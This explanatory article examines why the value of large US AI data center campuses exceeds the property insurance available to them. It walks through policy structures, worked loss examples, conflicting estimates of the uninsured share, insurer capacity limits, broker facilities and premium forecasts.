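# Why data center values exceed the insurance available for them

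## How very large properties are insured

Property insurance pays to repair or replace buildings and equipment after a fire, storm or other accident, and many insurers share the cost on a very large site. If a site is worth more than all of them together will cover, part of its value is uninsured. That gap may come from a shortage of insurance or from a reasonable choice by the owner.

That question has come up with the largest data center campuses in the United States, most of them built for artificial intelligence. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. A campus is a group of these buildings on one site that share power, cooling and network connections.

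### What stands on a campus, and who has a stake in it

The servers stand in racks in large rooms called data halls. The halls adjoin electrical rooms, which often contain lithium-ion batteries that supply power when the main supply fails, and mechanical areas, which house the cooling plant. AI servers give off more heat than moving air can remove, so pumps push water or a water-glycol mixture through wide pipes to the racks and on to the chips. Some campuses also have their own substations and gas turbines because the local grid cannot supply enough power.

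Insurers care about a data center's layout because it affects how much a single accident can destroy. *Data Centre Builders Risk (Engineering & Construction)*, from the insurance group Swiss Re, recommends at least 100 feet of clear ground between buildings and walls between halls that resist fire for two hours, preferably three around lithium-ion batteries. Ventilation can carry corrosive smoke from even a small fire across a wide area of electronics. The paper also warns, based on recent losses during construction, that one failed valve, weld or pump seal can flood a whole hall.

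A data center's land, buildings and servers may belong to different companies. A developer may own the buildings and rent them to a hyperscaler, which owns the servers. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that run computing services from very large data centers. The contractor has an interest in the unfinished work, a power supplier may own the generating plant, and a lender relies on the whole site as security for its loan. Each party has its own insurance requirements, as the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings notes in *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*.

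The insurance that lenders require can also change while the campus stays the same. In *The big deal about data centers*, Blum and Lederer, two directors at the ratings and analytics firm Moody's, write that private credit funds commonly finance construction and that banks usually replace them once the site has a steady income. The funds tolerate gaps in the insurance and charge for them through higher interest and fees. Banks lend more cheaply, but their regulators leave them less room to accept uninsured risk. An owner who wants the cheaper loan may therefore have to buy more insurance.

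### From construction to operation

During construction, the main policy is builders' risk insurance, which covers physical damage to the project. It should start as soon as there is something on site to damage, even if that is only graded ground or a delivery of materials, according to Paul Sovik-Siemens of Lockton, a broker (a firm that arranges insurance for buyers), in the law firm Reed Smith's podcast *Key insurance concepts and issues for data center construction projects*. In Lockton's experience, the owner often buys the policy, because the owner knows best how much rent a late opening would lose and may want cover for that too. The contractors also have rights under the policy, but the party listed as "first named insured" runs any claim and receives the money, so owners and builders negotiate hard over that position.

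Builders' risk cover ends at substantial completion, when the building is ready for its intended use. An operational property policy, sometimes issued by a different insurer, then replaces it. This policy covers damage to the finished site and, if the owner has bought business interruption cover, income lost during repairs.

The changeover from builders' risk to property insurance often leads to disputes. Chris Mosley, a lawyer at Reed Smith, described several lawsuits in which an owner, its builders' risk insurer and its property insurer disputed when the damage happened and whether there was a gap between the two policies. Delay makes a gap more likely, since the builders' risk policy can run out before the building is finished. Mosley advises asking for an extension five or six months ahead.

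A campus may have no single completion date, because the contractor hands over the halls in phases. One hall can be running customers' software while welders are still working in the next. Amy Gross, who leads North American construction insurance at Liberty Mutual, asked Snape in *Builders' risk ends where?* who pays if one loss damages both the finished and the unfinished parts. Liberty Mutual has begun adding a period of operational cover to the end of its builders' risk policies, so that the same insurer covers both parts. Zurich North America sells a policy with a similar feature for phased handovers, according to Construction Executive's *Risk Management for Data Center Construction and Operation* (2026). These policies address the dispute over who pays, but they do not in themselves raise the amount that insurers will pay.

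The building and the servers also often fall under separate policies. Swiss Re says builders' risk insurance typically covers the structure, the power and cooling systems and the cabling, but not the servers. *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, quotes Sedat Kunt, who leads builders' risk insurance in the United States for the broker Marsh. Kunt said most of these policies cover only the "core and shell" of the building, and the computing hardware goes into a separate operational program once owners and tenants start to install it.

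Not all contractors accept this division. At a conference covered in ENR's *Close the Gaps in Data Center Project Insurance Policies, Say Risk Managers*, Chase Leist of HITT Contracting told builders to make sure that the builders' risk policy includes the electronic equipment the owner supplies, because it is so expensive. His advice suggests that some policies leave the servers out. Even a policy that includes them may have a sublimit, a lower cap on what the insurer will pay for one kind of property. Construction Executive warns of such caps on high-value equipment.

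Other policies cover the equipment before it reaches the data hall. Servers and power equipment may be on a ship, in a warehouse or waiting on site, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance's $7 Trillion Question* treats transit, cargo or stock policies as essential for that period. Swiss Re asks owners to submit on-site power plants for separate cover. Gas turbines are so scarce that some projects buy second-hand ones, and a construction policy can cover less during testing if the machinery is second-hand.

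After completion, the owner still has to check what property the operational policy covers. Some policies exclude certain components or put sublimits on them, and many exclude the loss of electronic data, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025). A single figure for the insurance on a campus may therefore describe only one of several policies in force there.

### Limits, layers and shares

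A policy's limit is the most the insurer must pay for one loss. Buchanan, Afify and other actuaries point out in *Analysing the disconnect between the reinsurance submission and global underwriters' needs* (2017) that the limit may apply to the building, the contents, lost income or some combination, and that a building owner's policy may leave out the contents. They also note that if someone buys a $10 million policy on a $15 million property, insurance professionals may use "total insured value" for either figure. Total insurable value is the full cost of replacing everything at a site, and the limit can be far below it.

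US state insurance regulators define the deductible as the part of a loss that the policyholder pays (NAIC, *Glossary of Insurance Terms*). Buchanan and colleagues explain that insurers generally subtract it from the loss, not from the limit, so a large enough loss can still use up the whole limit.

Insurers restrict how much they will risk on any one site because a single fire or tornado could otherwise seriously harm them. Capacity is the total limit that insurers will sell on one risk at a price buyers accept. S&P Global Ratings judges that no single insurer can insure a hyperscale campus alone. Brokers therefore assemble groups of insurers and divide the limit among them.

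One way to divide the insurance on a large property is by the size of the loss. In *Global Reinsurance Corporation of America v. Century Indemnity Company*, a US federal court gave the small example of a business that buys a primary layer of $1 million and then a first excess layer of "$4 million in excess of the $1 million". The excess layer pays nothing until the loss passes $1 million, and then pays up to $4 million more. Insurers call the layers together a tower. The lower layers pay far more often than the upper ones, so an insurer usually charges more per dollar of coverage near the bottom.

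The other way is a quota share, in which several insurers each take a fixed percentage of the same premiums and losses. PropertyCasualty360's *Quota share arrangements in excess and umbrella liability policies* (2026) gives the example of four insurers each taking 25% of a $20 million layer. That article deals with liability insurance, which pays when someone sues the policyholder, but the arithmetic is the same for property. Large towers combine the two methods. An insurer can take different shares in different layers, or skip a layer and insure those below and above it. Amy Iannone of DPR Construction told ENR that many data center projects now use quota shares so that no insurer commits too much capacity to one project.

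Sharing cover among several insurers can make claims harder to settle. One insurer, the lead, normally sets the terms and the claims procedure, and the others agree to follow. A follower whose policy wording differs even slightly may refuse to pay a loss that the lead has accepted. PropertyCasualty360 describes a case in federal court in northern Indiana in which a jury awarded $112 million against seven insurers that had shared the cover on a storm-damaged factory. The owner had argued that the insurers blamed one another and delayed payment. The court upheld the verdict in 2024.

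Reinsurance and captives also affect who ultimately pays for a loss. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their risk. An insurer with a 40% quota share reinsurance contract gives the reinsurer 40% of the premiums and recovers 40% of the losses. A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Hyperscalers already use captives for a significant share of their risk, and S&P Global Ratings expects them to continue. A captive can issue a policy like any other insurer, but unless it buys reinsurance, the corporate group still bears the loss.

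### A worked example

Suppose one company owns a hypothetical campus with a total insurable value of $10 billion. The owner pays the first $100 million of any loss, a first layer of insurance pays the next $400 million, and a second layer pays the next $2 billion. The tower's total limit is $2.4 billion, and a loss of $2.5 billion uses it up.

The same rule gives the payment from each layer. If a layer has a limit *l* and starts at a loss of *a* (its attachment point), then for a loss *L* it pays

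min(*l*, max(0, *L* − *a*)).

The layer pays the part of the loss above its starting point *a*, up to its limit *l*. The first layer here has *a* = $100 million and *l* = $400 million. The second has *a* = $500 million and *l* = $2 billion.

If a fire causes $1.5 billion of damage, the owner pays the first $100 million, the first layer covers the next $400 million, which is its full limit, and the second layer covers the remaining $1 billion. An insurer with a 10% share of the second layer pays $100 million. If it has reinsured 40% of its share, it recovers $40 million and bears $60 million.

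If a tornado causes $4 billion of damage, both layers pay in full, for a total of $2.4 billion. The owner pays the first $100 million and the $1.5 billion above the top of the tower, for a total of $1.6 billion. The insurer with the 10% share pays $200 million, and would pay the same if the tornado destroyed the whole campus.

| Loss | Owner pays | First layer pays | Second layer pays | Insurers' part of the loss |
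|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $100 million | $200 million | nothing | 67% |
| $1.5 billion | $100 million | $400 million | $1 billion | 93% |
| $4 billion | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $2 billion | 60% |
| $10 billion | $7.6 billion | $400 million | $2 billion | 24% |

The limit is 24% of the value of the campus, yet insurers pay 93% of the $1.5 billion loss. Apart from the deductible, the owner pays nothing unless a loss exceeds $2.5 billion. Whether the $2.4 billion limit is enough therefore depends on how likely such a loss is. Insurers and owners usually choose a limit by estimating the probable maximum loss, which is the largest loss worth planning for.

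The example also leaves out a clause that would change the result. According to NAIC, most property policies contain a coinsurance clause, which requires the owner to insure at least a stated share of the property's value, usually 80% or more, or bear a larger share of any loss. On a $10 billion campus, an 80% clause would require $8 billion of cover. The owner in the example has 30% of that, so under the usual formula the insurers would pay only about 30% of even a modest loss. A limit far below the property's value works as the owner intends only if the insurers agree to omit this clause.

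If a tenant owns the servers, it has its own policy and perhaps its own tower, so one tornado can bring claims on both the tenant's and the developer's cover. An insurer with a 10% share of the developer's second layer may also have a share of the tenant's cover, in which case it could lose more than the $200 million in the example to the same tornado. Caroline St. Clair of the broker Aon told ENR that insurers and reinsurers often sell cover to several parties at the same campus.

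## Campus values and the share left uninsured

In November 2026, Rosanes reported in the trade magazine Insurance Business that up to half of a hyperscale campus's value may be uninsured (*Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*). The next day, San Jose wrote in the same magazine that a construction boom in storm-prone states was worsening the shortage of insurance capacity (*Data center scale is maxing out US insurance limits*).

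Rosanes's summary line gives no source for "up to half". The magazine's earlier coverage relied heavily on S&P and Swiss Re. Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* cited S&P's estimate that the largest projects are worth up to $30 billion, and Swiss Re's view that one campus can need $20 billion of cover for its buildings alone, about ten times what a traditional data center might have needed. The "half" probably comes from S&P too, because one of its analysts gave the magazine a similar figure in an interview, although that analyst was estimating the insured part of a campus.

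### How campus values grew

The insurer Zurich North America reports that the average value of the data center projects it insures rose from about $150 million to $3 billion in five years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026). That is a twenty-fold rise, or about 82% a year. Kroll's *The Physical Aspect of Digital Assets and AI* makes clear that the average covers only Zurich's portfolio, so some of the rise could come from a change in which projects Zurich chose to insure.

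Marsh's Sedat Kunt described a similar jump over a shorter period, telling ENR that data center projects were worth perhaps $1 billion to $2.5 billion two years earlier and now seem to be worth $5 billion to $25 billion. Projects above $10 billion are still largely in the United States, he said. Aon, whose figures fall between those of Zurich and Marsh, puts the average campus at $3 billion to $5 billion and expects the largest hyperscaler projects to reach $25 billion, according to Insurance Day's *Aggregation is a growing risk for data centre insurers*.

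Most data centers are far smaller than the largest campuses. S&P Global Ratings counts roughly 11,000 in operation worldwide, with a combined insurable value of more than $2 trillion, or about $180 million each. Insurers can usually cover a data center worth that much in full. The uninsured share is a problem at the few largest sites, and an industry-wide average would hide it.

Campus values have risen because a few technology companies are spending so much, especially on servers. In March, Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) cited forecasts that the five largest cloud companies would invest more than $600 billion that year, about three-quarters of it in AI infrastructure. By September, Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) put AI-related investment by the five largest US hyperscalers at more than $800 billion. Competition for skilled workers and specialized equipment has also raised the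 cost of rebuilding after a loss, so the insurable value of a campus can rise even if its owner adds nothing to it.

### What each estimate includes

Published values for a single campus run from $10 billion to more than $50 billion. Much of that spread exists because the estimates count different things.

In April 2026 S&P Global Ratings expected some hyperscale data centers to have insurable values of $10 billion to $30 billion "for the construction alone". It compared this with the largest bridges and tunnels, which can need insurance limits of $5 billion to $10 billion. Computing equipment and lost income could add materially to the construction figure. The S&P report also gives a range of $20 billion to $30 billion "per location", without explaining how the two ranges relate. ENR repeated the $10 billion to $30 billion range as the total value of a campus, omitting that it covered only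 construction.

Wells (2026), in *Hyperscale data centres a growing but increasingly selective opportunity for re/insurers*, reported that by June S&P's range for insured values during construction had risen to $20 billion to $50 billion. Two months is too short for the campuses to have grown that much, so S&P was probably looking at newer or larger projects.

Swiss Re's March report says construction alone can cost more than $20 billion, and that this figure can double once the owner installs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and other technology. A finished campus could therefore be worth about $40 billion. Swiss Re took the $20 billion figure from a 2025 report by the insurer Allianz, and Allianz Commercial (2026) repeated it in August, so the two companies' figures don't independently confirm each other.

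In September the Swiss Re Institute wrote that many AI campuses have a replacement value above $10 billion, including the GPUs, and that some reach $50 billion. Its two examples, both owned by Meta, are a campus in Lebanon, Indiana, that will cost more than $10 billion and the Hyperion project, which will cost more than $50 billion. A few other industrial sites are in the same range, such as leading semiconductor plants, which the institute values at $20 billion to $30 billion each.

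The upper figures from S&P and Swiss Re are hard to reconcile. Both are $50 billion, but S&P's is for the construction phase and Swiss Re's is for a campus full of GPUs. If servers double the value of a site, S&P's largest projects would be worth about $100 billion when finished. S&P may instead be counting servers installed before construction ends.

The broadest measure of value adds together what the developer, the tenant and others each want to insure at one campus. Caroline St. Clair of Aon told ENR that this total can easily exceed $50 billion, though no single owner would necessarily have that much to lose.

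| Source of the estimate | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk & Insurance, on Zurich | $3 billion on average | Data center projects that Zurich insures |
| ENR, quoting Marsh | $5 billion to $25 billion | Large projects under construction |
| S&P Global Ratings, April 2026 | $10 billion to $30 billion | Construction alone |
| Wells, on S&P in June 2026 | $20 billion to $50 billion | Insured value during the construction phase |
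| Swiss Re, March 2026 | More than $20 billion, which can double | Construction, then servers and other technology |
| Swiss Re Institute, September 2026 | More than $10 billion, up to $50 billion | Replacement value, including GPUs |
| ENR, quoting Aon | More than $50 billion | The interests of every party on one campus |

### The origin of "up to half"

In *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says* (Urosevic, Insurance Business), S&P credit analyst Patricia Kwan estimates that "only a third, maybe at best half" of the value of multibillion-dollar campuses is insured. The largest hyperscalers effectively keep the risk on the rest, which by her estimate is half to two-thirds of the value.

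ENR printed the same quotation, but other parts of its article contradict it. According to the summary under the headline, one-third to half of project values fall outside traditional insurance, and a caption attributes to S&P the claim that as much as half is uninsured. The simplest explanation is that someone applied Kwan's range for the insured share to the uninsured share. Rosanes's "up to half" matches ENR's caption and summary, so the November report may repeat the same mistake or rely on a different source.

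On a $20 billion campus, $10 billion to $13.3 billion would be uninsured by Kwan's estimate, but only $6.7 billion to $10 billion by ENR's summary.

Kwan's estimate is a judgment given in conversation. ENR wrote that S&P had "directly quantified" the gap, but S&P's April report contains no percentage. The report says that limited capacity will keep insurers from covering these campuses in full, and that owners will probably keep bearing some or all of the risk of lost income and damage to IT equipment. Kwan did not explain to Urosevic the method behind the estimate, or whether "campus" included the servers.

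Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* (September 2026) supports the direction of Kwan's estimate. It reports that the largest insurance packages typically cover up to $8.5 billion on projects worth up to $25 billion. If those two maximums belong to the same project, insurers cover 34% of its value. According to the article, many large projects are likely to be insured for less than half their value even if limits rise in the coming years.

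### Checking the estimate against Marsh's limits

A simple formula gives the share of a property's value that lies above the insurance limit:

uninsured share = 1 − limit ÷ value.

The result for the hypothetical campus in the worked example is 76%, but that describes only a total loss.

Marsh's figures are better evidence than the hypothetical campus because they come from actual policies. Kunt told ENR that the policies Marsh arranges for the biggest data centers tend to have limits between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion. On a $10 billion project, those limits leave 65% to 85% of the value uninsured.

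The 85% may be too high, since the lowest limits probably belong to projects worth less than $10 billion. For a $10 billion project, Kunt would start with a limit of $2.5 billion, which leaves 75% uninsured, and then refine the limit through risk modeling.

Kunt thought some projects might secure higher limits of $5 billion or $6 billion, depending on their lenders and the owner's tolerance for risk, but knew of only three placements in the industry above $5 billion. A $10 billion project insured for half its value would therefore be close to the top of what Kunt had seen. The table applies the formula to Marsh's usual limits, to $5 billion and to the $8.5 billion reported in the Hindustan Times.

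| Project value | $1.5 billion limit | $3.5 billion limit | $5 billion limit | $8.5 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 70% uninsured | 30% | none | none |
| $10 billion | 85% | 65% | 50% | 15% |
| $25 billion | 94% | 86% | 80% | 66% |
| $50 billion | 97% | 93% | 90% | 83% |

At the low end of Marsh's usual limits, $1.5 billion covers between a third and a half of a project worth $3 billion to $4.5 billion. At the high end, $3.5 billion covers the same share of a project worth $7 billion to $10.5 billion. Kwan's estimate therefore fits Marsh's limits for projects worth roughly $3 billion to $10.5 billion, a range that includes Aon's average campus. On larger projects, those limits leave a larger share uninsured than Kwan suggested.

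Rosanes's version, that up to half the value is uninsured, fits a narrower range of projects. Marsh's usual limits cover at least half the value only on projects worth up to $7 billion. For a campus worth $10 billion or more and still under construction, "at least half" is a better description of the uninsured share than "up to half".

According to Kunt, Marsh could place limits of $8 billion or $9 billion, higher than its usual limits, if the owner wanted cover for physical damage but not for delay in start-up. Delay in start-up cover pays for income lost when insured damage makes a project open late. On a $10 billion project, the higher limits would leave only 10% to 20% of the physical value uninsured.

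The broker Willis argues that many owners already buy too much insurance. Rosanes (2026) reported this view in July, in *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says*, four months before writing that up to half of a campus may be uninsured. Willis says the world's insurers can offer up to $15 billion for a large data center risk, though owners may have bought less, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance* (2026). Even a $15 billion limit would leave 40% of a $25 billion campus uninsured, and 70% of a $50 billion one.

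Rosanes's two reports are compatible because Willis compares the limit with the losses a site could realistically suffer, not with the site's total value. By that standard, an owner could leave most of a campus's value uninsured and still have bought too much insurance. So one can't tell from the uninsured share alone whether owners want more insurance than they can get. Kwan and Charles-Marie Delpuech, a colleague at S&P, told Urosevic both that investors object to the cost of premiums before a site earns anything and that insurers remain cautious about covering such large campuses.

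### Why the answers differ

Marsh's usual limits are for construction, while Kwan spoke of campuses in general. An uninsured share calculated during construction may be wrong a year later, because the operational policy that replaces builders' risk insurance can have a different limit, and the campus's value changes at about the same time as the owner or tenant installs servers.

Servers make the largest difference to the value. A hypothetical campus based on Swiss Re's figures has $20 billion of buildings and $20 billion of servers. If the developer insures the buildings for $5 billion and the tenant doesn't insure the servers, 75% of the buildings' value and 87.5% of the whole campus's value are uninsured. Even if insurers covered the buildings in full, half the campus's value would still be uninsured. That happens to match Kwan's "at best half", though Kwan gave no such breakdown.

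Servers may also account for most of the likely damage from some hazards. The analytics company Jupiter Intelligence modeled floods, wind and wildfires at more than 14,000 operating data centers worldwide. It attributed 61% of the risk to IT equipment and found that climate losses are largely uninsured, according to The Business Times' *Data centre investors underestimate climate risks, see these as ‘not a priority’*. This suggests that a calculation based only on the buildings could miss much of the risk, although the global result does not show what share of a large American campus is uninsured.

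Kunt told ENR that the rent lost through a late opening can, in some cases, almost equal the cost of construction. If a $2.5 billion limit has to cover both the damage and the lost rent on a $10 billion project, nearly $20 billion is at stake and about 87% of it is uninsured, compared with 75% when counting only the physical property.

The uninsured share also depends on how far the work has progressed. When a planned $10 billion campus has $4 billion of property in place, a $2.5 billion limit leaves 38% of that property uninsured. The same limit leaves 75% uninsured if all $10 billion is in place and still covered by the policy. Some policies stop covering finished buildings while work continues elsewhere, so the value they cover can fall as the campus grows. An estimate based on the final budget misses these changes.

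Analysts may also differ on whether to count a captive's cover as insurance. Suppose outside insurers provide $2.5 billion of cover on a $10 billion campus and the owner's captive provides another $3 billion without reinsurance. The uninsured share is 45% if the captive's cover counts and 75% if it doesn't. The higher figure is the share of a total loss that the owner's corporate group would bear. Kwan's remark that hyperscalers effectively keep the rest of the risk suggests the second approach.

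No public dataset shows what share of campus values is uninsured. Such a dataset would have to match every policy on a campus with the property and income it covers, on the same date. Marsh's records cover one broker's clients, and Kunt published only ranges. Insurers often don't know the total either, because separate policies on one campus make it hard to track, according to Swiss Re. S&P noted in the June report that Wells covered that reinsurers know even less about what underlies the risks insurers pass to them.

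## How much cover insurers will sell on one site

Each insurer caps what it could lose at one site, and those caps together determine how much cover an owner can buy.

### Why insurers cap their exposure

An insurer can predict its yearly claims fairly well if it covers many separate properties, but not if it covers one enormous property with the same average loss. Suppose one insurer covers a thousand properties worth $10 million each, and another covers a single campus worth $10 billion. Each property, including the campus, has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. (A real campus is much less likely to burn down completely, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.) Each insurer will pay an average of $100 million a year.

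The first insurer pays for about ten destroyed properties in a typical year. If the fires are independent of one another, it will pay for no more than 19 in at least 199 years out of 200, so $190 million is enough to cover its claims in those years. The second insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and $10 billion in the other.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from the average. For *n* equal properties with a total value of *V*, each with an independent chance *p* of destruction, it is

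standard deviation = *V* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

That gives $995 million for the campus and $31 million for the thousand properties.

Bad years require capital, the money an insurer holds beyond its premiums so that it can still pay claims. Investors expect a return on that money, and policyholders pay for it through the premium. Let *E* be the expected loss, *W* the largest loss the insurer wants to be able to pay, and *r* the return investors require. Premium and capital together must equal *W*, and the premium must cover both the expected loss and the investors' return. Ignoring running costs and investment income, this means that

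premium = (*E* + *rW*) ÷ (1 + *r*).

The table assumes a required return of 8% and enough money to pay claims in at least 199 years out of 200.

| | A thousand $10 million properties | One $10 billion campus |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $31 million | $995 million |
| Money needed to pay claims | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly premium | $107 million | $833 million |

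The campus costs almost eight times as much to insure, although its expected loss is no higher. A real insurer wouldn't set aside $10 billion for one campus, because the same capital backs thousands of policies that are unlikely to produce large claims in the same year. Sharing capital this way lowers the price, but only if the campus is a small part of what the insurer covers. An insurer with $5 billion of capital could survive losing a $250 million share of a campus, but not the whole campus.

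The lower risk of the thousand properties also depends on their losses being independent. Correlation runs from 0 for unrelated losses to 1 for losses that always happen together. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of properties would raise the standard deviation from $31 million to $104 million. Swiss Re Institute warns that data centers often share designs for batteries, cooling systems and firmware, so the same fault can cause losses in different parts of the world. An insurer with small shares in forty campuses may therefore be less diversified than it appears.

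Reinsurance lets an insurer sell a higher limit. A treaty is a reinsurance contract that covers a whole group of policies, usually up to a fixed amount per site. If an insurer will risk $100 million of its own money and its treaty covers the next $150 million, it can sell a limit of $250 million. To sell more, it can buy facultative reinsurance, which covers a single risk. But reinsurers also have caps, for the same reasons as insurers. According to the trade site Artemis, Swiss Re's chief economist, Jérôme Haegeli, told a briefing in Monte Carlo in September 2026 that insurers quickly hit their risk limits on data centers and that much of the risk will need reinsurance.

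### What individual insurers offer

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to about $250 million of net capacity on a data center construction project, according to brokers cited by Snape in June 2026. "Net" normally means the amount an insurer keeps after buying reinsurance. A $10 billion limit would require 40 shares of that size, and a $20 billion limit would require 80.

In April, S&P Global Ratings said it understood that some large commercial insurers were offering limits "in the low single-digit billions" on one data center. S&P also described the amounts that insurers keep as relatively modest, so an insurer that sells a $2 billion limit is probably passing most of it to reinsurers. Five such insurers could in theory provide $10 billion, but only if reinsurers agreed to take most of it.

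FM (2026), an insurer owned by its policyholders, announced in January that it could provide up to $5 billion of capacity for data centers, and called its limits the largest in the industry. At the time, it insured about 1,100 data centers worth $250 billion in total, an average of about $227 million each, so few of them could have needed close to the new maximum. FM is also strict about how its clients design their buildings. Marsh's Sedat Kunt told ENR that buyers who want higher limits need to use insurers like FM, and advised involving FM during construction, before the operational policy begins.

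### How brokers' facilities work

Assembling dozens of insurers for each new project is slow, so brokers have begun to recruit them in advance through arrangements called facilities. A panel of insurers agrees terms with the broker and commits capacity before any particular project needs it. Each insurer typically agrees to take a fixed share of every project that meets the facility's rules. When a client brings a suitable project, a lead insurer assesses and prices it, and the others take their shares on the same terms. Because they all use the same policy wording, the insurers are also less likely to dispute a claim among themselves.

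Marsh launched Nimbus, its facility for data center construction, in June 2025. It offered up to €1 billion of construction cover in the UK and Europe, plus up to €350 million for delay in start-up, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2025). By September, Marsh had extended it to the United States, with corresponding limits of $1 billion and $365 million, Insurance Journal reported. In January 2026, Marsh raised the total to $2.7 billion, including delay in start-up and business interruption, roughly double the US limit in September (Marsh, 2026).

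Aon's Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program grew even faster. Aon raised its limit from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal, and to $3.5 billion in April. In July, Aon (2026) announced an increase to $5 billion for construction, delay in start-up, property damage and business interruption. The program has separate limits for other risks, including $500 million for cargo and up to $1 billion for terrorism.

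Willis worked with Zurich on Digital Infrastructure Protector, a single policy that combines construction, operational property, marine and cargo cover. It offers more than $3 billion of capacity, according to WTW's *Willis launches Digital Infrastructure Protector* (2026).

| Provider | Highest advertised limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FM | $5 billion | January 2026 |
| Marsh (Nimbus) | $2.7 billion | January 2026 |
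| Willis, with Zurich | More than $3 billion | April 2026 |
| Aon | $5 billion | July 2026 |

### Why the limits do not add up

The four limits in the table total $15.7 billion, but an owner could not expect to buy that much by combining them, partly because the same insurer may belong to several panels. Marsh and Aon both recruit from Lloyd's, the London marketplace where groups of investors back specialist insurers, and from insurance companies outside it.

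Suppose an insurer will risk no more than $300 million on any one site. It has a 10% share of a $3 billion insurance facility, which exposes it to $300 million, and a 10% share of a $2 billion facility, which exposes it to $200 million. If one campus used both facilities, the insurer's exposure would be $500 million, so it would have to withdraw $200 million. If every insurer in the smaller facility were in the same position, the two facilities together would provide $3 billion of cover instead of $5 billion.

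A facility's advertised limit can also include capacity from elsewhere. Aon says a panel of insurers backs its $5 billion limit "together with other leading facilities and products", so some of that capacity may also be counted in other advertised limits. Insurers on different panels may also depend on the same reinsurers. Each advertised limit is a maximum, and insurers may offer less on a site with poor fire protection or a high risk of tornadoes.

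Estimates for the whole market avoid some of this double counting. James Nelson, who leads the US data center practice at the broker Lockton, put worldwide capacity at about $15 billion to $20 billion (Snape 2026, *Data center buildout pushing insurers toward reinsurance and global capacity*). Willis's estimate of up to $15 billion is at the bottom of that range. Nelson said that most projects Lockton sees are well below these amounts, but that owners of projects worth more than $20 billion would have to look beyond the usual insurance centers in the United States, the UK and Bermuda.

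Owners have bought much less than that on actual projects. The largest reported packages cover about $8.5 billion. In March 2026, the law firm Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* described developers who were seeking higher limits of $10 billion.

### Several policies at one address

The separate parties on a campus compete for the same insurers' capacity, and Aon estimates that their combined values can exceed $50 billion. If insurers worldwide will risk only Nelson's $15 billion to $20 billion on one site, that would cover just 30% to 40% of $50 billion, however the parties divided it.

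An insurer can reach its cap on one site gradually, through shares of separate policies. Suppose an insurer with a $250 million cap takes $100 million of the developer's policy, $80 million of the tenant's server policy, $40 million of the power plant's policy and $30 million of a supplier's cargo policy. If one tornado could trigger all four, the insurer has reached its cap and should refuse any further share, even for a new client.

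The insurer may not realize that it has reached the cap, since different departments may have sold the policies to different policyholders. Nelson gave the example of an insurer that covers a building for one client and the GPUs inside it for another without immediately noticing the connection. In *Insurers warned over ‘invisible’ accumulation risk in hyperscale data centers* (Urosevic, 2026), S&P's Charles-Marie Delpuech noted that liability policies and suppliers' cargo policies can also add to exposure at the same campus. The connection is even harder to find once insurers have bundled their policies into reinsurance treaties. A reinsurer may then have exposure to one campus through treaties with several insurers.

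Better records could reduce the amount of cover insurers offer, at least at first. An insurer that finds it has $400 million at risk on a site where it meant to risk $250 million will probably want to cut its share. But an insurer that can't tell what it already covers may refuse a project it could safely accept.

The analytics company Verisk (2026) launched a database in September to help insurers find these overlaps. It lists more than 2,500 data centers in the United States and gives the rooftop location of each building. For many, it also lists the footprint, construction type, floor area, capacity and backup systems, though the detail varies. Insurers often have incomplete or inconsistent location data, so two policies on neighboring buildings may look unrelated. With the database, an insurer can match both policies to the buildings they cover and test them against the same simulated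 storm in Verisk's catastrophe models.

The database covers fewer than half of the more than 5,500 data centers that Blum and Lederer count in the United States, although the database and their count may differ in how they count buildings and sites. Its listed fields describe the buildings but not their insurance. An insurer still has to know which equipment, income and liabilities each of its policies covers, and a reinsurer needs the same details from every insurer whose policies it reinsures.

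### How much premium the sector could bring in

Insurers have a strong reason to solve these problems because they expect data centers to bring in large premiums. Swiss Re Institute cites an Aon estimate that these premiums will reach $10.6 billion in 2026, which news reports often credit to Swiss Re.

| Forecaster | Premium | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Aon | $10.6 billion | 2026 |
| S&P Global Ratings | $10 billion of new premium | 2026 |
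| Swiss Re | $24.2 billion | 2030 |
| Aon | About $85 billion in total | 2026 to 2030 |
| Swiss Re Institute | $91 billion in total, with a range of $80 billion to $105 billion | 2026 to 2030 |
| Howden | $26 billion in total | 2024 to 2030 |

The $24.2 billion forecast comes from Swiss Re's March report, which Carrier Management (2026) covered. Premiums would have to grow about 23% a year to reach that figure from Aon's $10.6 billion. At that rate they would total about $84 billion over the five years, close to Aon's forecast and within Swiss Re Institute's range.

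S&P's figure may not independently support Aon's, because the two may measure different things. S&P wrote of $10 billion in "new premiums", while Snape described the same figure as premium for construction-related cover alone. If S&P meant premium on top of what insurers already collect, the total for 2026 would be higher than Aon's estimate.

Howden, another broker, forecasts $26 billion over seven years, an average of $3.7 billion a year, which is about a third of what Aon expects for 2026. Swiss Re Institute says Howden used a more conservative method. The difference is too large to come from growth assumptions alone, so Howden probably counted fewer kinds of insurance or fewer data centers.

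Only part of this premium would pay for cover against damage to a campus. Of Swiss Re Institute's $91 billion, $49 billion is for property insurance and $18 billion for engineering, which includes construction. The rest is for liability, marine, credit and surety cover. The institute left out cyber insurance because tenants, rather than data centers, are the main buyers.

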